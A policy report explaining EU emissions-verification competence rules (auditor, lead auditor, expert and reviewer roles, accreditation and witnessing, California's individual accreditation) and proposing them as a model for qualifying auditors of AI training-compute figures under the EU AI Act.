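# Emissions verifier competence rules and sector scopes as a model for AI compute auditor qualifications

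## What do emissions verifiers do, and why compare them with AI compute auditors?

An emissions verifier is a firm that checks a company's report of its greenhouse gas emissions. In the European Union, a verifier needs accreditation, a national body's formal confirmation that the firm is competent, and may work only in the industries listed on its certificate. A compute auditor would be a person or firm that checks an AI developer's statement of how much computation went into training a model. EU law already bases some duties on that amount. As of December 2026, no accredited profession of compute auditors appears to exist, and anyone creating one would have to decide what its members should know. The EU's emissions rules already answer a similar question for people who check a different technical figure.

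### The chain of checks

The EU Emissions Trading System is a cap-and-trade market that opened in 2005. The EU limits the total emissions of the power stations, factories, airlines and other businesses in the system, and each business must hand in one tradable permit, called an allowance, for every tonne of carbon dioxide (or its equivalent in other gases) it emits. A company that under-reports its emissions pays for fewer allowances than it should, so the market works only if somebody checks the reports.

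The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set the rules for that check in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) and amended them in 2020 and 2024. The operator, the company that has to report, monitors its emissions through the year under a plan that the competent authority (the national regulator for the trading system) has approved in advance, then writes an annual report. It also finds, hires and pays the verifier. According to the Commission's quick guide for operators, *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), the verified report is due by 31 March, and verifiers should begin their analysis by September of the reporting year so that the operator has time to correct any problems they find.

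This arrangement has an obvious weakness, since the verifier is paid by the companies it checks. The regulation imposes several duties to counter this. A verifier must be independent of both the operator and the competent authority, act in the public interest, and plan its work with professional scepticism, which means allowing for the possibility that the report is seriously wrong. Before accepting a client, it must determine whether the job falls within its accreditation, whether it has the people for a plant of that complexity, and how much time the work will take. The contract must allow it to charge for extra hours if the plant turns out to be more complicated than it looked.

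The verifier then assesses where the emissions report could be wrong, normally visits the site, and compares the reported figures with evidence such as fuel slips, meter calibration certificates and the operator's spreadsheets. When it finds an error, it tells the operator, who has to correct it. The verifier lists any uncorrected errors in its verification report. The operator sends the emissions report and the verification report to the competent authority. If the verifier could not verify the emissions report as satisfactory, the authority makes its own conservative estimate, which avoids understating the emissions.

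The authority settles how the operator should measure by approving a monitoring plan, and the verifier checks whether the operator followed it. The European Commission explained in the regulation's recitals, which give the reasons for the regulation, that the approved plan is the verifier's reference point. The verifier must still report any monitoring that breaks the EU's monitoring rules, even if the authority approved the plan.

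A national accreditation body oversees each verification firm. It assesses the firm before granting a certificate, accompanies some of the firm's staff on site visits, checks the firm every year, and reassesses it before the certificate expires, after at most five years. It can also suspend, narrow or withdraw the accreditation. Accreditation bodies are themselves subject to peer evaluation. Once a body has passed, every member state must accept its certificates, so a Polish steelworks can hire a Dutch verifier.

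### What a verification opinion states

A verifier gives an opinion, with reasonable assurance, on whether an operator's report is free from material misstatements, which is narrower than a general statement that a company's figures are true. The European Commission's regulation defines "reasonable assurance", "misstatement" and "material misstatement". A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, excluding the measurement uncertainty that the monitoring rules allow. It is material if, alone or together with others, it exceeds a numerical threshold called the materiality level or could affect how the competent authority treats the report. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the verifier expresses it positively by concluding that the report is free from material misstatements, rather than making the weaker statement that it noticed nothing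 wrong.

Suppose a plant reports 100,000 tonnes of emissions and the materiality level is 5 per cent, or 5,000 tonnes. A metering error that leaves out 2,000 tonnes is not material by itself on the numerical test. Three such errors leave out 6,000 tonnes, which makes the uncorrected report materially wrong.

The regulation also defines three risks that can together lead a verifier to the wrong opinion. Inherent risk is the chance that a figure is wrong before anyone has checked it. Control risk is the chance that the operator's own checks fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the verifier misses it too. For example, a gas meter may drift, the operator's calibration routine may miss the drift, and the verifier may accept a calibration certificate without noticing that it belongs to another meter. The verifier has little power over the meter or the routine, but it can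 reduce detection risk by making more checks or by sending people with the competence to spot a wrong certificate.

### Accrediting a firm and certifying a person

The legal definition of competence is "the ability to apply knowledge and skills to carry out an activity", so knowledge alone is not enough. An engineer who can explain how a gas meter works but cannot trace its readings through an operator's records to a yearly total is not competent to verify that total.

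The EU confirms this ability mainly at the level of the firm. To accredit a firm as a verifier, the national accreditation body attests that it meets both the regulation and the relevant European technical standards, chiefly EN ISO 14065, the standard for bodies that verify greenhouse gas reports. The firm must have an internal process to ensure that all its people are competent for their tasks. The accreditation body examines this process and a sample of the people at work, but it does not license individuals.

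When an authority certifies a person, it examines that individual and attests to what they can do, and the holder keeps the certificate when changing jobs. The regulation allows a member state to have a national authority certify individuals (natural persons) as verifiers, if the state can document that the authority is about as credible as a peer-evaluated accreditation body. A certified individual must meet the same requirements as an accredited firm. No member state had set up such a scheme as of March 2022, when the European Commission updated its guide for operators.

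Accrediting firms and certifying individuals each have advantages. An accredited firm can assemble a team in which nobody has to know everything, and the firm remains answerable for the work after a team member leaves. But the accreditation body sees only some of the staff, so it relies heavily on the firm's own judgment of the rest. A personal certificate is direct evidence about the person who visits the site, but poor evidence about whether that person has the time, colleagues and independence to do the work properly.

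### Training compute and the EU AI Act

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for very large and very small values. FLOP here means total operations, not operations per second. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips would take just under twelve days.

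Regulators took an interest in this number largely because it is available early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a developer can estimate it before training and know it before release. The number also tracks the cost of training, and models trained with more compute have generally performed better. But the study warns that the link between capability and the compute of the main training phase has weakened, because developers increasingly gain capability in other ways, such as by letting a model compute for longer while it answers. It still concludes that no better proxy exists before deployment.

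The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bases legal duties on the number. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It classifies a model with such capabilities as having systemic risk. The model's developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

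The first of two forms of reporting is notification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it, and must include the information needed to demonstrate this. The developer may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues suggest that the notification should include the training time, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the model's basic architecture, so that the Commission could check the estimate itself.

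The other form is documentation, which under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources, but then neither figure is independent evidence for the other. The developer keeps the documentation until the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, asks for it.

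Smaller amounts of compute can also have legal consequences. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative level at which a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In both cases, the company's legal position depends on its own count of operations.

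None of this had changed by late 2026. That July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. But the amendments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, do not change Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XI, and the National Law Review lists the duties for general-purpose models among those not delayed. The Commission's power to fine developers of these models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. In late November, the Commission's Article 51 page still gave the threshold as 10^25.

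The threshold may change, because the Commission must update it when technology makes that necessary. It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 because the existing threshold catches too many older models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany also wanted a higher figure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed itself by the following April, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months. A higher threshold would reduce the number of developers with something to verify, but auditors would need the same knowledge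 to verify it.

### Why compare the two

The AI Act has no equivalent of the emissions verifier. Neither the two articles nor the annex requires developers to hire an outside checker, so the figure passes from the developer straight to the Commission. Yet the problem closely resembles the one emissions verifiers exist to solve. In both cases, the party whose obligations depend on a technical quantity also calculates it, from records that outsiders cannot ordinarily see. Someone else must be able to check the figure against those records. A refinery reports a number of tonnes to its regulator and holds the fuel slips and calibration certificates behind it. Similarly, the Commission receives a number of FLOP, while the AI developer holds the model's design and the logs of which chips ran and for how long.

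Erben and colleagues propose that developers calculate training compute in two ways, from the hardware and from the model's design, and that a large gap between the results be a reason to investigate. They also note that cloud companies hold data on customers' workloads that could be used to estimate the size of a training run, though the legal authority to obtain it is unclear and the companies may resist to protect client confidentiality. Whoever compares the figures must be able to recognize when a gap has an innocent explanation. Such comparisons would do little to find training runs that a developer never declared, which the study treats as a separate problem with its own remedies, such as a register of large computing clusters and protection for whistleblowers.

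Emissions operators and AI developers have slightly different incentives to under-report. Every unreported tonne saves an operator money, whereas a FLOP count matters most near a legal threshold. If a developer reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure could be wrong by half and the model would still be far above the threshold. But a developer that reports 9.5 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.05 × 10^25 escapes the presumption with an error of about 10 per cent. The second part of the emissions definition, under which a misstatement is material if it could affect how the authority treats the report, therefore suits FLOP counts better than a fixed percentage.

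A larger difference is in the rules and guidance available to the checker. An emissions verifier works with a binding EU regulation on monitoring, a plan that the authority has approved for the site, and years of official guidance and templates. For training compute, Erben and colleagues found no standardised measurement method that covers different model architectures and ways of training. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding, and according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for any standard on such models. A compute auditor would therefore have to judge the counting method as well as the count, which requires more expertise than checking a calculation against an agreed rule.

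Emissions verifiers also have many clients, who return every year, so new staff can learn on the job and accreditation bodies have plenty of real work to observe. In late 2024 only "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Even with tens of models above the threshold, compute auditors would have few places to practise, and losing one client could cost a firm much of its income. The case for borrowing from the emissions system therefore depends on its detailed rules about what a verifier must know and who confirms that the verifier knows it.

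## Who does what in an emissions verification team?

A verifier assembles a team for each operator. Articles 37 to 40 of the European Commission's regulation set out what the people involved must know and who is responsible for their work. A team needs at least a lead auditor. The verifier adds auditors and technical experts if verifying the plant requires them, and reconsiders the team after studying the operator's documents. It must also appoint an independent reviewer from outside the team.

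These articles have changed little. The latest amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025), changed them only to cover climate-neutrality reports, in which some operators show whether they have met the targets in their climate plans.

Every member of the team must understand their own role and speak the language their tasks require. At least one person must be able to work in the language that the member state requires for the verification, and at least one must have the technical competence to assess how the plant being verified monitors its emissions. If the team also checks the data that determine how many free allowances the plant receives, it needs someone who understands those data too.

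### Auditors

Article 38(1) requires an auditor to know the law and the relevant standards, have knowledge and experience of auditing data, be able to carry out a verification, and have knowledge and experience of the industry.

The legal part covers the directive behind the trading system, the EU regulations on monitoring and verification, and any rules and guidance issued by the country where the auditor works. An auditor who moves from Dutch plants to Polish ones therefore has to learn the Polish rules and guidance, even though the EU regulations are the same.

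An emissions auditor has to know how to audit data, which includes applying the materiality level, analysing inherent and control risks, choosing samples, and assessing an operator's IT systems and internal checks. European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2022), which is mandatory for the association's member national accreditation bodies, describes emissions verification as closer to an audit of information and data than to an audit of management systems. A management system auditor mainly checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them. An emissions auditor checks this too, but also has to trace reported figures back to the meter or weighbridge they came from, compare them with outside sources such as suppliers' invoices, and redo calculations.

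The ability to carry out a verification overlaps with this, but it has more to do with judgment. In its 2012 guidance on competence for the regulation's predecessor, the European Commission gives examples such as telling facts from inferences, challenging the operator's assertions, and balancing attention to detail against a sense of what the total should be.

The industry requirement depends on the groups of activities on the verifier's certificate, so ten years of experience in paper mills does not qualify an auditor to verify a refinery. The 2012 guidance, which is not binding but is still used by accreditation bodies, includes a long table of examples. Refinery verifiers, for instance, should understand the emissions from regenerating catalysts. Airline verifiers should know which flights the trading system covers and how an airline works out the density of its fuel.

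### The lead auditor

A lead auditor must meet all the requirements for an auditor and must also have "demonstrated competence to lead a verification team" and to be responsible for the verification. Years of experience as an auditor would not be enough, since someone who has worked on many verifications may never have led one.

According to the European Commission's guidance, the lead auditor analyses the type of plant and where its figures are most likely to be wrong. The lead auditor uses this analysis to write the verification plan, which sets out what the team will check and which data it will sample. The lead auditor also chooses and briefs the team, runs the site visit, and deals with the operator and the independent reviewer. Auditors can do much of the detailed work, including compiling the file and writing the verification report. An auditor who thinks the plan needs to change tells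 the lead auditor, who decides.

The lead auditor is also expected to challenge the team's findings, which is one reason the job requires knowledge of auditing as well as management. For example, a lead auditor who knew nothing about sampling could not tell whether a colleague had checked enough invoices.

European co-operation for Accreditation requires lead auditors to delegate tasks only to people competent to do them. It also advises firms to record any limits on a person's competence and the support they need. A firm could therefore send an auditor who understands fuel calculations but has little experience with instruments that measure gas in a chimney, as long as someone else handled the instruments.

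A lead auditor who has verified the same plant for five years in a row must not work on its verification for the next three. The firm can keep the client, and the rule does not apply to other team members. The Commission presumably singled out lead auditors because they decide what to check and how far to trust the operator, so their familiarity with a plant does the most harm.

### Technical experts

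A technical expert contributes detailed knowledge of a subject. The European Commission's guidance mentions IT, calibration equipment, technical standards, industrial processes and languages. Experts also need a "sufficient understanding" of the law, data auditing and verification work, though not an auditor's full competence in any of them. A chemist unfamiliar with materiality, for example, might spend two days on a discrepancy of four tonnes, or mention one of 40,000 tonnes only in passing.

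Article 40 does not require experts to know the industry, so a database specialist who knows nothing about steelmaking can help verify a steelworks' emissions.

Experts carry out specified tasks under the "direction and full responsibility" of the lead auditor, or of the independent reviewer if the expert is helping with the review. The lead auditor decides what the expert will do and for how long. An expert who finds a problem reports it to the lead auditor, who decides what to do about it. If the lead auditor accepts an expert's mistake, the lead auditor is responsible for the result.

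The European Commission requires auditors to know the industry themselves, with experts supplementing their knowledge. It could have required auditors to know only about auditing and left all knowledge of the industry to experts. Anyone designing a compute audit team would face the same choice. The Commission does not explain its decision in detail, although it notes in the regulation's recitals that effective verification requires a full understanding of the operator's activities.

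A practical reason for auditors to know the sector themselves is that somebody has to know when to call the expert. Cement kilns, for example, produce dust, and some plants discard part of it. The limestone in that dust may already have given off carbon dioxide, but the discarded dust doesn't end up in the finished product. An auditor who knew nothing about cement could match every tonne of product to a weighing record, find no errors, and see no reason to ask about the dust or call an expert.

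The disadvantage is that people who understand both auditing and a particular industry are harder to find than people who understand only one of them, and a firm needs some for every industry it wants to work in. Using experts makes hiring easier, because an auditor of cement plants does not also have to be an analytical chemist.

### The independent reviewer

Before issuing a verification report, the firm must give the draft and the whole file to an independent reviewer, who must not have done any of the work under review. The reviewer considers whether the team followed the regulation and the firm's procedures, used professional care and judgment, and gathered enough evidence for reasonable assurance. The reviewer must also consider anything that happens later that could change the report, such as the operator sending in a revised figure.

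The reviewer must meet the same standard as a lead auditor. The regulation gives no reason for this, but it is probably because the reviewer has to check the lead auditor's decisions. These include many of the important ones in the file, such as where to take samples, how far to rely on the operator's own checks, and whether an error is material. A less competent reviewer could confirm that the file was complete but would struggle to tell an experienced colleague that the sample was too small.

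Article 39 also requires the reviewer to have "appropriate authority", since a reviewer's competence would achieve little if the lead auditor could ignore them. Under the European Commission's guidance, this authority includes the power to reject the draft report and the file as unsound. If anyone threatens that authority, or if contact with the lead auditor compromises the reviewer's objectivity, the firm must appoint another reviewer.

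Reviewers must also be able to judge whether information is complete, challenge gaps and contradictions, and check data trails. For example, a reviewer might trace the plant's yearly fuel total back through the monthly sheets in the file to the invoices. If the trail ends at a spreadsheet whose figures nobody checked against other records, the file does not support the total.

The reviewer works mainly from what the team recorded, so this kind of review is good at finding weak reasoning and missing evidence. It is much less likely to reveal a fuel tank that the team didn't notice on site.

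When the reviewer lacks the competence to assess a technical issue, the firm "shall" request an expert, whereas it "may" use experts to support its auditors. European co-operation for Accreditation also requires firms to include the reviewer when they analyse, before taking on a client, whether they have the necessary competence. This makes it less likely that a firm will discover shortly before the March deadline that none of its reviewers understands the plant.

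### One-person teams and outside help

For a simple plant, the whole team can be one person. That person must meet all the requirements for an auditor and a lead auditor, as well as the team's requirements on language and technical competence. The firm still needs a separate reviewer, so every verification involves at least two people.

A verifier may outsource some of its work, but Article 43 forbids outsourcing the independent review, the agreement with the operator or the issuing of the report. Without this rule, an accredited firm could sell the use of its name without ever checking the work. The ban on outsourcing the review probably matters most, because the review is the firm's last chance to stop a bad report.

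Hiring individuals under contract does not count as outsourcing if the firm takes full responsibility for their work. These contractors must agree in writing to follow the firm's procedures and confirm that they have no conflict of interest. A small verifier therefore appears able to use a freelance reviewer, although it could not send the file to another company for review.

### An example: a cement plant

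Cement is made mostly from clinker, which a plant produces by heating limestone and other materials in a kiln. The carbon dioxide comes partly from the fuel and partly from the limestone, which releases it when it becomes calcium oxide. Under the European Commission's guidance, people who verify clinker production should understand two ways of calculating the limestone's share. Method A uses the carbonate in the materials entering the kiln, and method B uses the amount of clinker produced.

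Suppose a plant uses method B, makes a million tonnes of clinker a year and reports 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It is among the largest plants, so its materiality level is 2 per cent, or 16,000 tonnes. The plant recently replaced its laboratory test for calcium oxide with an analyser that scans the clinker on a conveyor belt. The verifier sends a lead auditor, an auditor who knows cement, and a chemist as technical expert.

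The auditor checks the kiln data by tracing the clinker total back to the weighing records, comparing the fuel figures with invoices and changes in stock, and asking what happens to the dust. In this case, the auditor finds that the operator's spreadsheet omits an invoice for 1,000 tonnes of petroleum coke, which releases about 3,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned.

The chemist judges the new analyser. By comparing its readings with laboratory tests of the same clinker, the chemist finds that it reports 63 per cent calcium oxide when the true figure is 65. Each tonne of calcium oxide formed from limestone corresponds to about 0.785 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the error leaves out:

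1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.785 = 15,700 tonnes

An auditor who only traced data would probably have missed this, because the operator had copied the analyser's readings correctly into every later calculation.

The chemist reports the finding, but the lead auditor decides what it means for the opinion. The lead auditor also has to look for gaps between other people's tasks. For example, the auditor has checked the tonnages and the chemist has checked the analyser, but perhaps nobody has checked whether the plant took samples as often as its approved sampling plan requires. The lead auditor is best placed to notice this, having assigned the tasks.

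Suppose the operator disputes both findings and corrects neither error. Each error is below the 16,000-tonne limit, but together they total 18,900 tonnes, so the report contains a material misstatement. Suppose also that the lead auditor mistakenly compares each error with the limit separately and drafts a favourable opinion. The independent reviewer should notice, when following both figures through the file, that nobody added them up, and can refuse to approve the draft. A reviewer who could not follow the chemist's reasoning would need help from an expert, ideally a different chemist.

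Finally, someone the firm has authorised signs the verification report on its behalf, relying on the reviewer's conclusions and the evidence in the file. The regulation does not require this person to be the lead auditor. But the report must name the lead auditor, the reviewer, the auditor and the chemist, so the competent authority can see who was involved.

### The rules for imported goods

The EU now applies a similar system to imports of cement, steel, fertilisers and some other goods. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism puts a price on the emissions from making these goods, and if an importer uses a factory's actual emissions instead of default values, a verifier has to check them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets the requirements for these verifiers and is meant to be consistent with the emissions trading rules. It keeps the same four roles but changes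 some details.

| | Emissions trading system | Imported goods |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor's extra requirement | Demonstrated competence to lead a team and be responsible for the verification | Demonstrated competence to communicate in English |
| Independent reviewer's standard | Lead auditor's standard, plus review skills | Auditor's standard and English, plus review skills |
| Who must have technical competence specific to the plant | At least one person in the team | At least one auditor in the team |
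| Who directs technical experts | Lead auditor or reviewer | Auditors or reviewer |
| What the verifier may not outsource | Agreement with the operator, review, issuing of the report | Review, drafting and issuing of the report |

Reviewers and lead auditors still have to meet the same competence standard, which under these rules is to satisfy the requirements for an auditor and speak English. The main change is that neither has to have shown an ability to lead a team. Lead auditors still direct and supervise the work and are responsible for it, so a sensible firm would look for this ability anyway. The language requirement makes sense because verifiers must write these reports in English and the factories may be anywhere in the world. The European Commission does not explain why it left out leadership.

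The newer rules, for imported goods, are slightly stricter about knowledge of the industry. The trading system requires "at least one person" in the team to have the technical competence for the particular plant, and that person could be an expert rather than an auditor. Under the newer rules, it has to be an auditor. However, the newer rules are less clear about who is responsible for experts. Experts work under "the CBAM auditors" (CBAM is the border mechanism), not specifically under the lead auditor. If a chemist working with three auditors at a cement plant in Turkey made a mistake, it would be harder to say which auditor should have caught it.

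## How is a verifier's competence tested?

A verification firm evaluates the competence of each member of its verification teams, and the national accreditation body evaluates the firm.

### Tests inside the firm

Article 36 of the European Commission's regulation requires each verifier to run a "competence process". The firm first writes competence criteria, which set out the knowledge and skills it expects of everyone who works on verifications and of people in each role. The criteria for a role must be specific to each scope of accreditation, so a firm that verifies both refineries and aluminium smelters needs two versions of its criteria for auditors.

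These criteria must conform to the articles on each role, but those articles are too general to test anyone against directly. For instance, they require an auditor to have knowledge and experience of sampling, without describing what a competent auditor does differently from an incompetent one. The European Commission's guidance on competence is more concrete. One example is an auditor who finds a fault in an operator's data system and checks a larger sample in response, which an evaluator can watch for.

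Article 36 requires a "sufficiently competent evaluator" to assess every auditor and lead auditor, and to observe them on site during a real verification. European co-operation for Accreditation is stricter, and doesn't let a firm designate anyone as a competent auditor until an evaluator has watched them on site. The evaluator must be at least as competent as a lead auditor and must know the firm's evaluation procedures well. The firm must also keep records of how each person demonstrated their competence and for which industries, and a training certificate would not be enough.

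Suppose a verifier hires an engineer who has run a glass furnace for six years but has never audited data. After some training, the engineer visits a glassworks with a verification team while an evaluator watches. The engineer asks good questions about the raw materials, but accepts the operator's year-end stock figure without asking who measured it or how. Even with the engineer's six years in the industry, the firm then has to arrange more training or supervised work, and keep monitoring the engineer until they show that they meet the criteria.

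Testing continues after someone qualifies. The regulation requires firms to monitor everyone's performance "regularly" but sets no interval. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of accreditation bodies, requires monitoring every year and on-site observation at least once every three years. The European Commission wrote "at least annually" into its newer law for verifiers of imported goods, but that law doesn't apply to the emissions trading system, where the yearly minimum still comes from EA. EA's publications list showed the document containing this minimum as current and mandatory in October 2025 (EA, 2025).

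Observing independent reviewers on site is less useful, because they work mainly from the file. The firm has to choose another way to monitor them. For example, it could ask a second reviewer to examine a file that the first had approved, and see whether both found the same gaps.

Before accepting a client, a firm also checks the competence of the team as a whole. Three auditors might each meet the firm's criteria but still make a bad team for a plant that measures its emissions continuously in the chimney, if none of them understood the instruments. European co-operation for Accreditation requires firms to keep a record of this check for every verification.

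The firm has a conflict of interest because it writes the criteria, employs the evaluator and benefits when a candidate passes. A firm that is short of auditors in February, with reports due at the end of March, has a reason to be lenient. It must review its own process regularly, but if its standards are low, it may well be satisfied with them. The second level of testing exists partly to address this problem.

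### Tests by the accreditation body

A firm applying for accreditation must submit its competence criteria, the results of its evaluations and other documents on staff competence. Under Article 48, the accreditation body reviews these documents, visits the firm's office to examine a representative sample of its verification files, and watches its staff at operators' sites. The European Commission requires this last step, called witnessing, to cover a representative part of the scope the firm has applied for and a representative number of its staff.

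Assessors who witness a verification observe it without interfering. They can see things that rarely appear in a file, such as an auditor walking past a fuel tank without asking what is in it. But the team knows it is being watched and will probably be more careful than usual. A file review avoids some of this problem, because the team wrote most of the file before anyone knew an assessor would choose it. The assessor reads the whole file, including the records of the team's competence. The assessor can also interview staff about how they carried out a past verification.

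If the assessors find failings, the firm must correct them by a deadline. The accreditation body can ask for evidence that the correction worked, or return to check.

After granting a certificate, the accreditation body must repeat the office visit and some witnessing every year, starting within 12 months. It can also carry out an extraordinary assessment at any time. The firm must report significant changes immediately so that the accreditation body can decide whether one is needed. The departure of its only refinery auditor would presumably count as a significant change.

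Under Article 54, the accreditation body must suspend a firm or narrow its scope if it commits a serious breach or repeatedly fails to meet the requirements. The body must withdraw the accreditation if the firm doesn't fix the problems that led to a suspension, if it deliberately gives false information or conceals information, or if a court finds a senior manager or a member of the verification staff guilty of fraud. A firm can appeal, but the decision takes effect as soon as the firm receives it.

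Narrowing the scope is the most precise of these penalties. A verifier that does poor work in refineries can lose the right to verify them but continue to verify paper mills. But Article 54 contains no penalty for individuals. An auditor whose poor work contributed to a suspension can move to another verifier, leaving the new employer to discover the weakness.

Regulators can also find weak work, because they read verifiers' reports. European co-operation for Accreditation tells accreditation bodies to consider regulators' feedback when they decide whom to watch. Under the European Commission's rules for imported goods, if a regulator finds that a verifier has broken the rules, the accreditation body must treat the finding as a complaint and deal with it within three months. This usefully adds to the other tests because it starts from mistakes in finished work rather than from a visit the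 verifier knew about.

### Choosing which verifications to watch

An accreditation body can't watch every auditor in every industry, so Annex F of the rules from European co-operation for Accreditation sets out how to choose a sample. It sorts the groups of activities on verifiers' certificates into nine clusters, each containing groups that require similar competence. Within each accreditation cycle of up to five years, the accreditation body must witness at least one verification in every cluster that the verifier covers and review at least one file from every group. It must review a file on fuel combustion, the most common activity, every year. If the verifier has clients that measure their emissions continuously, the body must witness a verification at one of their plants at least once per cycle.

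For example, a firm with 20 auditors and lead auditors might verify power stations, paper mills, steelworks and mineral products. These fall into three clusters, because power stations and paper mills share one, so the accreditation body would have to witness at least three verifications. The actual number would probably be at least five, because the regulation requires some witnessing each year. If the assessors saw two people on each visit, five visits would show them at most ten of the 20. The firm itself has to observe all 20 on site at least once every three years, or about seven a year. The accreditation body therefore learns about many of the auditors only from the firm's records.

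The sample can also miss whole industries. The group for mineral products includes cement, lime, glass, ceramics, mineral wool and gypsum. An accreditation body could meet the minimum by watching a verification at a glassworks and reading the file on a brickworks. It would not learn whether the firm's people know to ask about discarded dust at a cement plant. Annex F lets accreditation bodies decide whether to do more where an activity is complex or its emissions are large.

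A new firm can't issue verification reports without accreditation, but nobody can witness its verifications until it has clients. Annex F therefore allows the accreditation body to accredit such a firm after visiting its office and assessing its people's competence there, for example by interviewing them. The firm must then give notice of all its verifications, so that assessors can attend the first, or one of the first, in each cluster. An early client may still receive its report from a team that no outside assessor has watched. If assessors find failings, the body may begin to suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

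If a firm has done no work in a group of activities by the time of its reassessment, the accreditation body must remove or suspend that part of its scope unless the firm has equivalent evidence that it is still competent, such as a related accreditation.

### The assessors' own competence

These tests depend on assessors who can recognise good work. Under Articles 58 to 60 of the European Commission's regulation, an assessment team is organised much like a verification team, with a lead assessor and, where necessary, other assessors and technical experts. At least one person must know how plants in the relevant scope monitor their emissions and be able to assess a verification in that scope. At least one must know the relevant national law and guidance. Experts work under the direction and responsibility of the lead assessor, who must have demonstrated the competence to lead an assessment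 team.

Assessors must know the emissions trading rules and meet the general international standard for accreditation bodies. Their data auditing requirement is weaker than the one for auditors. An auditor needs both knowledge and experience of data auditing, whereas an assessor can rely on training or on "access to a person" with the knowledge and experience. An assessor who has never audited data could therefore judge someone with ten years' experience. Assessors visit many firms and can compare them, which may reduce the problem, but comparison is a poor guide if most firms make the same mistake. The European Commission's rules for imported goods require assessors to know data auditing themselves, with no option to consult someone else instead.

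### Degrees, exams and years of experience

Article 38 requires "experience" of data auditing and of the industry, but the firm decides how much is enough. Articles 36 to 40 do not require anyone to have a degree, pass an exam or work for a minimum number of years.

European co-operation for Accreditation adds no such requirement because, it says, experience, qualifications and training "do not by themselves demonstrate that an individual is competent", although they are ways to become competent and are useful as entry requirements. A firm may therefore require its auditors to have engineering degrees, but it still has to watch them work.

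Two international standards also deal with competence. One of them, ISO 14065, gives regulators and accreditation bodies a basis for assessing the competence of verification firms, according to the International Accreditation Forum, a worldwide association of accreditation bodies (IAF, 2024). Like Article 36, the standard is addressed to the firm.

ISO 14066 covers the competence of verification teams. The original 2011 edition applied only to greenhouse gases. *Validation and Verification* (2024), a bulletin from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, explains that the 2023 edition covers environmental claims in general and adds a principle of impartiality. NABCB (2025), from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, notes that the standard is not tied to any programme and that a programme's own competence requirements apply on top of it. Firms had until the end of August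 2025 to adopt the new edition, except where local law still referred to the old one.

Neither standard appears to require a degree, an exam or a set number of years of experience. A single requirement would be hard to fit to everyone who might use such a broad standard, because a good background for checking a refinery's emissions may be useless for checking a claim about water use. Any fixed requirement would have to come from the programme, and the EU's programme has none.

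### California's accreditation of individuals

California, which runs its own greenhouse gas reporting programme, takes a different approach. Its climate and air-quality regulator, the California Air Resources Board, accredits both firms and the individuals who work for them, and calls the individuals "verifiers". According to the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Accreditation Requirements for Verifiers* (2024), the regulator first screens applicants' education and professional experience. Applicants then take its free training and must pass an exit exam. The regulator doesn't recognise accreditation from other greenhouse gas programmes, so an experienced European lead auditor would also have to take the course and the exam.

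| Qualification | Experience | Training and exam |
|---|---|---|
| General verifier | A combination of education and work experience | General training and exit exam |
| Lead verifier, by promotion | Two years of verification work, covering at least three verifications in the programme | No further training |
| Lead verifier, by direct entry | Four years leading the preparation of emissions inventories, or as a lead environmental data or financial auditor; relevant graduate work can replace up to two years | General training and exit exam |
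| Sector specialist | Two years of experience related to the sector | Sector training and exam, in addition to the general ones |

The sector qualifications cover oil and gas, transactions in fuels and electricity, and process emissions, which come from industrial reactions rather than burning fuel. The regulator says these sectors call for specific knowledge because their reporting companies have high emissions, strict fuel-testing requirements or other complications. Someone who passes a sector exam but lacks enough experience can reapply after gaining it, without retaking the exam.

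The California Air Resources Board publishes the names of the verifiers it accredits. In orders from 2026, it recorded that individual verifiers had passed the exit exam and listed the sections of the reporting rules that the exam was based on. Anyone hiring a verifier can look them up, which is impossible in the EU, where the public certificate belongs to the firm.

Firms also need accreditation. A firm must have at least five full-time staff, including two accredited lead verifiers, and professional liability insurance of at least $4 million. It must also have procedures to support technical training and prevent conflicts of interest. It can use subcontractors, but they must be accredited verifiers and don't count towards the five staff.

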